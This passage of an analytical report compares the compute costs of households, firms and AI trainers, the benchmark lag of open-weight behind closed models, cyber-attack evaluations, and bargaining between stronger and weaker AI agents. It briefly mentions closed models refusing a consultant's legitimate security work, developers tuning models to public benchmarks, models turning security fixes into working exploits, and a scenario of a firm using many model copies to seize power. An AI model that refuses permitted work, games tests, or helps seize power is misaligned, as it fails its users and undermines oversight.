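To produce one token, a chip has to read all the active weights from memory and do about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read. When the chip serves only one user, reading takes far longer than arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

Batching makes use of this idle time. The chip reads a weight once and applies it to the requests of many users before going on to the next weight. Erdil, then at the research organisation Epoch, describes the simplest case, in which one chip runs a model that uses all its weights for every token and the texts are short:

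time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

chip time per token = (time per token)/b

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, C the number of operations the chip can do each second, and b the number of requests in the batch. The first term in the brackets is the time for reading, and the second is the time for arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

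As long as reading is slower, adding another user costs nothing and delays nobody. This stops when the two terms are equal, at a batch size of:

b* = pC/2B

Beyond b*, a larger batch makes every user wait longer without making tokens cheaper. A provider with enough customers will therefore keep each chip's batch close to b*, while a household with one user can only run at b = 1.

The 27-billion-parameter model in the table has 17 gigabytes of weights. An RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 terabytes a second from memory, so it needs nearly 10 milliseconds to read the weights for each token and produces about 100 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second and does about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Its best batch size for this model is about 95, at which it produces about 18,000 tokens a second in total.

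To turn these speeds into costs, suppose the card costs $2,500, lasts four years and draws 600 watts, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The H100 costs $2 an hour, including power. The costs below ignore the rest of the household's computer and all losses on both sides.

| Hardware and use | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming card, one request at a time, one hour a day | 100 | $5.09 |
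| Gaming card, one request at a time, day and night | 100 | $0.53 |
| Gaming card, ten requests at once, eight hours a day | 1,000 | $0.09 |
| Data-centre chip, 95 requests at once, day and night | 18,000 | $0.03 |

The household in the first row pays about 170 times as much per token as the data centre. Most of the difference arises because its card sits idle for 23 hours a day and serves one request at a time during the other hour. An office that shares the same card among ten people pays only about three times as much as the data centre. A school or a housing co-operative could therefore avoid most of the cost disadvantage by sharing a machine.

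The household's disadvantage is modest in absolute terms. An hour of output a day comes to about 131 million tokens a year, and generating them on the household's own card costs roughly $665 more than the data centre's bare cost. Somebody who fears losing access may consider that a reasonable price for insurance, especially if they would have bought the card for games anyway.

Energy efficiency explains much less of the gap. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) measures accuracy on a set of tasks per unit of power, and finds that local chips would have to improve about 1.5-fold to match data-centre ones. On the same measure, local AI improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, doubling about every ten months, through better models as well as better chips. The paper notes that computing efficiency doubled every 18 months between 1946 and 2009, which helped work move from mainframes to personal computers.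 But efficiency gains alone would not fill a household's batch.

Erdil checked his calculations against market prices. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips sold output from Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second for 20 cents per million tokens, and from Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second for 90 cents. These prices appeared to be less than twice the cost of renting the chips. Customers therefore receive most of the saving from batching when several companies compete to run the same model. Closed models lack this competition because the owner decides who can run them.

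Large operators can also sell speed to customers willing to pay more for it. Splitting a model across several chips can make it faster because each chip reads only part of the weights, but the chips lose time exchanging results. Erdil's fuller formula accounts for both effects. Under his assumptions, Llama 3 70B at 16-bit precision runs fastest on about 26 H100s, producing about 240 tokens a second for each user. A single chip with the same bandwidth as an H100 would produce 24, if it could hold the model. Running a model across many chips at its fastest costs about three times as much per token as running it at its cheapest.

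Amazon Ergo is an example. Amazon's ordinary service produces over 400 tokens a second, while a faster service, which uses a new chip designed only for inference, reaches 2,200. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that the faster service was available only as a limited preview, with no price yet. In a time-limited contest, someone running the same weights on ordinary hardware would get less than a fifth as much reasoning done.

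#### Large models need larger batches

A mixture-of-experts model is relatively easy to run for a single user but hard to run for a small organisation. For one user, the hardware has to read only Ergo's active weights, about 35 gigabytes per token. Ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on AI chips, could do this at a tolerable speed, about 14 tokens a second with a bandwidth of half a terabyte a second.

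As more users join the batch, their tokens use different experts, until the machine is reading nearly all the weights at each step. Ergo has 20 times as many parameters in total as it uses for each token, so it needs a batch about 20 times as large as a dense model does to make full use of the arithmetic units. That is about 1,900 simultaneous requests on H100-class chips, instead of 95. A national tax office might have that many, but few hospitals would. As open-weight models get larger and use a smaller share of their weights at a time, the cost advantage of big operators grows.

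Amazon's prices offer another check. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per task on Amazon's own set of software tasks. An organisation that rented eight chips for a total of $16 an hour and ran one task at a time at the same speed would pay $3.81 per task. To match Amazon's price, it would need to run about three tasks at once, day and night, or about eleven at once if it paid for the machine all week but used it for only 40 hours.

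A software company with a few dozen programmers could keep the machine that busy, but a small law firm probably couldn't. In *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, Gupta (2026) likewise reports that Ergo costs more when businesses run it themselves, and that they accept the higher cost to keep their data in house.

### How many copies a trainer can run

The same chips can train a model and then run it. A training run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, needs:

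10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

This takes about 30,000 H100s if each runs at 40 per cent of its maximum speed. Renting them for 100 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million.

Suppose the owner uses these chips to run Ergo. Each token takes about two operations for each of Ergo's 55 billion active parameters, or 1.1 × 10¹¹ operations. The chips could therefore produce about 10⁸ tokens a second. If each copy produces 50 tokens (about 37 words) a second, the chips could run about 2.1 million copies.

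This estimate is far too high for serious work, because it counts only the arithmetic the chips can do. The chips have about 2.3 million gigabytes of memory. If they work in groups of 16, each group has to hold its own set of Ergo's weights, which leaves about a million gigabytes in total for the copies' notes. That is half a gigabyte for each of 2.1 million copies. If each copy needs five gigabytes for a long task, the number of copies falls to about 200,000. Communication delays and uneven demand would reduce it further.

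A trainer's own best model may also be larger than Ergo. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 450 billion active parameters. A model of that size takes eight times as many operations per token as Ergo, which lowers the original ceiling from 2.1 million copies to about 260,000, before accounting for any memory limit.

Even by cautious estimates, one server with 1.4 terabytes of memory can run about 140 copies of Ergo. Loading the model leaves about 700 gigabytes free, and each copy needs five gigabytes for its notes. The owner of the training cluster could run about 1,400 times as many copies. In the planning dispute from the first section, the residents could use a capable assistant for every letter, but a company with access to the cluster could assign several hundred copies to each paragraph.

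However, the number of copies is a poor guide to how much useful work they would do. Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a check by many copies is less reassuring than a check by many independent people. Copies also need separate tasks and access to the relevant records, and someone has to deal with what they produce. A planning officer, for example, can read only so many submissions in a day. An advantage in the number of copies is therefore most useful for work that is easy to divide and that a computer can check, such as searching software for flaws.

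#### What Anthropic reports about training compute

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). For several years, many people had treated 10²⁶ as a typical size for a frontier run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed the lower figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He credits them to rapid progress in algorithms and regards training compute as a poor guide to a model's capability, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

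According to backslashN, an Anthropic employee clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models used considerably less than the limit. Nesov noted that "most" allows exceptions, and thought that Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest models, probably used more. Anthropic also told Willison (2025) that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations and a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is consistent with the disclosure.

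The figures weaken the claim that trainers stay ahead because they own enormous clusters. Many governments and large companies could pay for a run of this size, but they do not know how to get a frontier model out of it. Anthropic learned how partly through experiments that the figure for the final run does not include. Those experiments also need a lot of compute, so the advantages of chips and knowledge are hard to separate.

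backslashN saw the news as bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, less visible ones might be enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations, which 30,000 H100s could perform in 100 days. Only a state or a large company could assemble that many H100s, though the requirement would keep falling over the years.

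A trainer that uses less compute for training does not necessarily have fewer chips. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $2 an hour, that would have rented about 2.3 million H100s for the quarter, about 75 times as many as the run in the example used. The comparison is rough because some of the money went to other things and Anthropic uses other kinds of chips. But it suggests that the size of a training run greatly understates how many copies of a model the trainer can run.

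Much of this capacity is already used to serve customers. A trainer that wanted a million copies for its own use would have to turn paying users away, break its promises to them, or buy more chips. This restrains an ordinary company more than one that has decided to use its models to seize power, as in Davidson's scenario.

### Whether machines for running models can train them

Large inference clusters can often train models as well, because most of them contain the same chips as training clusters. Memory and communication are the two obstacles to training on smaller machines.

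Training a model takes much more memory than running it. The standard training method stores the weights, the current adjustment to each weight and a record of previous adjustments, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter. Running a compressed model takes 0.64 bytes per parameter. A 32-gigabyte card that can comfortably run a 27-billion-parameter model can train a model of only about 2 billion parameters from scratch, even with no memory set aside for anything else.

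Adapting an existing model is much easier. The owner can leave the compressed weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, usually on a card not much larger than the one needed to run the model. This is enough for the specialised models that Drago and Laine want small businesses to have.

Communication is the main obstacle to combining many small machines. If people with gaming cards trained a 72-billion-parameter model together and each sent a two-byte adjustment for every weight, each would send 144 gigabytes. That would take more than three hours at 100 megabits a second. A machine in the Solar Open cluster could send it in about a third of a second over its 3.2-terabit-a-second network links. Developers of internet training reduce the problem by letting each site do many steps between exchanges and by compressing what the sites send, but the gap is too wide for these methods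 to close completely.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would need about 180,000 RTX 5090s working at 30 per cent of their maximum speed, and far more people than that own gaming cards. But each card could hold the training data for its share of a large model only if their owners split the model into very small pieces, which would have to exchange results at every step over household connections.

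Public training runs over the internet have been much smaller. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained in 2024 by contributors on several continents, used about a trillion tokens, so it took about 6 × 10²² operations, or about 1/1,700 of 10²⁶. Covenant-72B followed in 2026 with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations, or about 1/210 of 10²⁶. Its participants mostly needed data-centre hardware, so the run did not show that households could train such a model on their own computers.

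#### Reinforcement learning as inference

Dispersed owners have a better opportunity in reinforcement learning, because much of it is running the model. The model attempts each problem many times, and the developer scores the attempts before adjusting the weights. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six. But generation uses the chips less efficiently, for the reasons Erdil describes.

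For example, suppose generation runs at 10 per cent of a chip's maximum speed and learning at 40 per cent. If the model learns from every attempt, generation takes 57 per cent of the chip time. If the developer keeps only a quarter of the attempts, because the others were too easy or too hard for the model to learn from, generation takes 84 per cent.

Reinforcement learning can matter a lot. Kaplan's data include each model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The models also differed in other ways, and the evaluations used different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement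 learning. But the results make it unlikely that pretraining accounts for most of the recent differences between these models.

Generating attempts requires little communication between machines. A central machine sends out the current weights from time to time, and the others send back text, which is tiny by comparison. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter take up 64 gigabytes, which takes about nine minutes to download at a gigabit a second. The machines that generate attempts don't need fast connections to one another, and they need only enough memory to run the model. Owners of inference hardware could therefore do a large part of this work without a training cluster.

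Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, tried this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Contributors' machines generated the attempts, and a smaller group of machines adjusted the weights. The project started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, so the contributors still depended on a trainer to pre-train a model and publish its weights.

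## Benchmark comparisons of downloadable and closed models

A trainer's leverage over a holder depends partly on V_own, the value the holder gets from its own model. Nobody can measure V_own for every holder, so researchers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. For two leading open-weight models of 2026, the measured lag behind closed models ranges from two months to more than eight, depending on the benchmark. Holders whose machines can't run the largest models are further behind.

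### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually find the first closed model that scored at least as high as an open-weight model on a benchmark. The lag is the time between that closed model's release and the release of the open model's weights.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares downloadable and closed models released since May 2024, using the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *AI Trends*, the index relies on item response theory. This method from educational testing estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so models tested on different tasks can be compared on one scale.

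| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. If a new leading open-weight model came out every 100 days and each was 64 days behind at release, the lag would range from 64 to 164 days and average 114. The lag is therefore shortest on release day, and a hospital that spends a month testing a model before using it adds another month.

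The lag also depends on which countries' models a holder is willing to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese and Ergo is American, so a ministry that refuses Chinese models is about six months behind instead of three. Although the Chinese model leads among downloadable models, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average.

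### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

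A small difference in score can change the measured lag by months because closed models' scores rise in jumps. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released that April, scores 149.2. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, so the lag is 8.5 months. With 1.1 more points, DeepSeek's model would have passed both GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5 Pro. The lag would then have been 5.2 months, measured from the release of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for the DeepSeek score runs from 147.5 to 151.2, so chance alone could account for three months of the lag.

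The choice of tasks matters just as much. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, about level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December. An online chart, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, shows much shorter lags for both models using the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis measure.

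Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same two models on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, from *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
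| Epoch AI's index, requiring a full match | 8.5 months | 6.9 months |
| CAISI's broad set of tests | About 8 months | About 6 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |

Both models did relatively worse on the long network attack than on the short tasks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also couldn't tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

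Other tests from autumn 2026 point to a similar lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking. That estimate uses Epoch AI's index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

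#### Whether the lag is shrinking

Estimates differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the later figure of four months as a slight widening. But AISI found that the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months for the two models in the table.

The most optimistic account is *Are Open Models Catching Up?* by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. OpenAI's o1-preview began the era of reasoning models in September 2024, and an open-weight model matched it after 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months,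 and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time roughly halves with each era.

This lag measures how quickly other developers copy a breakthrough, but the leaders keep improving their models in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after Kimi K2.6 came out. Predictions of full convergence have also done badly so far. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* studied the same kind of gap and predicted the date it would disappear. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

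### From months to points

A lag in months doesn't tell a holder how much worse its model is. That also depends on how fast the frontier moves:

gap ≈ lag × pace

Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. At the faster pace, a lag of four months should mean a gap of about 4.7 points between the best closed and open-weight models. But Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points in early 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11.

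Most of the discrepancy comes from how the two estimates treat near-ties. The four-month estimate treats an open-weight model as equal to a closed one when it is slightly but not significantly worse, while the 8-point estimate includes these small differences in full. Requiring a full match gives a lag of six months and a predicted gap of 7 points, which is within the measured range. The remaining one-point difference may come from the jumps between releases, which a smooth trend ignores.

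The relation also holds for a single model. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed on 5 March 2026. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, 144 days after that date. At 14 points a year, a 144-day lag implies a gap of 5.5 points. The actual gap was 5.2 points, since Anthropic's Fable 5, then the highest-scoring closed model, was at 162.5.

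If progress speeds up, a steady lag produces a growing gap. The last row below is hypothetical.

| Pace of the frontier | Gap if the lag stays at six months | Lag if the gap stays at seven points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 3 points | 14 months |
| 14 points a year | 7 points | 6 months |
| 28 points a year | 14 points | 3 months |

The right-hand column suggests that the shrinking times Cloutier and colleagues report may not mean that open-weight models are catching up. When all models improve faster, open-weight models can reach old milestones sooner while staying just as far behind in ability. A holder therefore can't tell from a halved lag whether the gap in ability has narrowed without also knowing how the pace of progress has changed.

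The length of tasks that models can complete shows the same effect on a scale that is easier to picture. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task would take a skilled person if a given model succeeds at it half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. (Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open-source AI.) The task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so the ratio between closed and open-weight models is:

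2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the best closed model can do a 12-hour task half the time, the best open-weight model can do a task of about 7 hours at the same success rate. If the doubling time fell to 2.75 months and the lag stayed the same, the closed model could do tasks about three times as long as the open-weight model could, or 12 hours compared with 4.

In Mozilla's own fit, by contrast, the length of tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and a small difference between two fitted growth rates is a weak basis for a forecast.

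### Tests that developers can prepare for

Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark, or at least learn what kind of questions to expect. Cloutier and colleagues note that a developer can raise its score by building training exercises that closely resemble the test. All developers have a reason to do this, but Epoch AI thinks makers of open-weight models probably do it more aggressively, because their models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. Its estimate of four months may therefore be too low.

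CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 allows a comparison. It includes PortBench, a non-public test in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, public science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025, public mathematics problems | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
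| SWE-Bench Verified, public software repairs | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench, non-public software translation | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 is within six points of GPT-5.5 on the three public tests but 36 points behind on PortBench. Preparation for the public tests could explain this, but so could the tests' difficulty. Scores can't differ much on a mathematics test where every model gets close to 100, but they can differ widely on PortBench.

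The best evidence of inflated scores comes from conflicting assessments of GLM-5.2's coding ability. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both less than ten weeks old at the time. On a software test that CAISI wrote itself, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. A faulty installation is an unlikely explanation, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results.

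Cloutier and colleagues similarly preferred Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on the benchmarks they chose. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better tools but largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work. Someone who downloads Kimi K3's weights does not get those tools, and the model may be less capable than its scores suggest.

Closed models kept a clear lead in some kinds of work that matter to offices. In a test cited by Mozilla, models had to find several facts scattered through a million-token text, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41. By contrast, Kimi K3 ranked first when developers voted on website code written by models, and it came within half a point of OpenAI's best model at operating a computer through typed commands. Mozilla notes that vendors ran most of these tests themselves.

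An index averages over such differences, and its mix of tests may not suit a particular holder. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current Intelligence Index is primarily in English and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. A Welsh-speaking council that wants to translate its minutes would learn little from the index and would do better to test the candidate models on last year's documents.

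### What fits on one server or one card

Comparisons of the best open-weight models assume that anyone who has the weights can run them. CAISI tested a version of GLM-5.2 that stores about one byte per parameter, or roughly 744 gigabytes. Some people who have the weights lack the hardware to run that version. The 479-gigabyte version that fits on a large workstation may be less accurate, so the published scores may not apply to it.

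In September 2026, Mozilla compared the best Intelligence Index scores available at each level of hardware. The best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader. The best model for a single server was ten points below the top score, and the best for a single graphics card was 23 points below. If the top score is the closed leader's, as the wording suggests, anyone limited to one server loses three points by giving up closed models and another seven because of the hardware. With one graphics card, the loss from hardware is 20 points. In both cases, more memory would help more than closing the gap between the best open-weight and closed models.

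In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on one gaming card lagged leading closed models by 6 to 12 months, but its newer scores suggest a longer lag. Google's Gemma 4 31B would take about 20 gigabytes when compressed, so it fits on a 24- or 32-gigabyte card. It scored 142.4 on release in April 2026, a level OpenAI's o1 had passed 15.5 months earlier. Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145.0 the same month, about 12 months after OpenAI's o3 had exceeded that score.

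This doesn't prove that people with gaming cards are falling further behind, because Epoch's 2025 comparison used different measures, including users' votes, and the intervals around the 2026 scores are several points wide. Small models released since April may also do better. But Epoch warned in 2025 that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer than any of these figures. A household's own model will probably be at least a year behind.

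### Models that nobody outside can test

All these comparisons measure time from a closed model's public release, but its developer can use it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For a more recent case, they suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be about 114 days before it released Fable 5.

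On that assumption, the lag between a trainer and a holder is much longer than the published lag. Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days. Adding 114 days makes the lag 289 days, so Anthropic's own staff could have been using a model of that quality more than nine months before anyone could download Ergo. The extra delay matters to somebody who fears what the trainer itself might do, but not to somebody competing with Anthropic's paying customers, who also had to wait for the release.

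Some models never get a public score. Epoch lists an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind as unreleased and leaves it off the index. Raschka likewise warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Raschka became curious about the lag because of news about cryptography. On 30 November 2026, three days before Raschka's comparison, Anthropic published a new attack on some lattice problems, which underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the attack.

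The attack shows that Anthropic was doing advanced work with a model that no public index covers. It doesn't show how far ahead that model was, because Fable 5.2 might have found some of the same results with enough time and hardware. Outsiders can't reliably tell whether the hidden part of the gap is a few weeks or most of a year.

Ordinary customers may also get less than the tests suggest. CAISI and AISI ran the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public versions block some requests. A closed model may refuse a security consultant's legitimate job that a weaker open-weight model will attempt, which would make the practical gap for that consultant smaller than the measured one, or even reverse it.

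### What a gap in points is worth

On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points more has ten times the odds of solving a given task. The effect of such a gap depends on how hard the task is:

| Stronger model's chance of success | Weaker model's chance, 400 points below |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

The same difference in benchmark scores can give a trainer little leverage over one holder and a great deal over another. A clinic whose letters are mostly easy would notice some extra mistakes with the weaker model, but somebody working at the limit of what the stronger model can do would find the weaker one almost useless.

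Kimi K3 is an example of a small overall gap that hides a large one in hacking ability. In July 2026, it was only about five points behind Fable 5 on Epoch's general index. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested whether it could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript software into attacks. Kimi K3 produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine, for none of the flaws, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average. In the simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

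But a holder's model can become useful, or dangerous, while it is still far behind the frontier. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, despite its lag of six to seven months, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

Mozilla cites a benchmark of professional work on which Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. A lead of that size means that graders should prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time and Kimi K3's the rest of the time. Experiments with real opponents would be needed to show whether a client or a court would choose the same way.

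A lower price can also offset part of a performance gap. AISI allowed each model the same number of tokens, but at the developers' advertised prices a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so $85 would buy about 71 attempts with DeepSeek. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 97 per cent. The true figure would be lower because repeated attempts by one model tend to fail at the same place, and the user would still have to recognise the attempt that worked.

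## Experiments that set weaker models against stronger ones

A benchmark tests each model alone, so it can't show how a shopkeeper's model would fare against her landlord's better one. Since 2025, researchers have set weaker models against stronger ones in bargaining and simple games. They have also compared large and small models in two less direct contests, persuading voters and finding software flaws. Bargaining with a weaker model usually cost the user a modest share of the price, but on the hardest security tasks weaker models often found nothing.

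### Bargaining between unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closest to real trade. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted and at what price. The agents then bargained and closed deals on the office messaging system without human approval. Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000.

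For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a user roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, a seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

The participants hardly noticed the difference. They saw the results of all four markets before Anthropic told them that the models had differed. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

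The participants were volunteers from one company with little at stake, and Opus may have done better partly by finding better opportunities rather than by bargaining better over the same ones. Anthropic also sells the stronger model. But an earlier experiment by outside researchers supports the same conclusion. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over 50 electronic devices, vehicles and homes. The seller knew the wholesale cost, the buyer had a budget, and the two had up to 30 rounds to agree.

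To measure the cost of using a weaker agent, Zhu and colleagues compared prices in the 39 cases where all seven pairings of models reached a deal. DeepSeek-R1 paid 7 to 14 per cent less when it bought from one of three weaker models than when it bought from a copy of itself. Weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 paid its copy. The percentage loss in profit can be much larger than the change in price. If a car dealer normally keeps 20 per cent of the price as profit, the weak sellers' average price reduction of 9.5 per cent would take nearly half of that profit.

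DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, while GPT-3.5, the weakest seller, is closed. Someone with a server big enough to run DeepSeek-R1 would therefore have had the advantage. People whose hardware limits them to small models are worse off. Zhu and colleagues tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger versions got better deals as both buyers and sellers. They warn that shoppers with small models on their phones could face merchants with large ones in the cloud.

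Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, in which the buyer knew more than the seller about likely demand. When they paired two OpenAI models in every combination, the buyer got the following share of the total gain from the contract:

| | GPT-5.2 selling | GPT-5-mini selling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buying | 37.9 per cent | 52.3 per cent |
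| GPT-5-mini buying | 35.2 per cent | 41.9 per cent |

Against GPT-5.2, buyers using the smaller model did 2.7 percentage points worse, and sellers using it did 14.4 points worse. Sellers with weaker models also lost more than buyers with weaker models in Zhu's experiment, but in Project Deal their losses were about equal.

Ability predicted the outcome less well when the models came from different companies. Qwen3-Max, the strongest Alibaba model in the test, kept only 27 per cent of the gain when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Google's model made aggressive first offers, while Qwen3-Max tended to add a margin to its costs and then make concessions. These habits may come from training, and they can affect the outcome as much as the difference between a company's large and small models.

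#### Mistakes that cheap tools can prevent

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. A short program that calculates the profit before the agent signs would block such contracts and would run on any computer.

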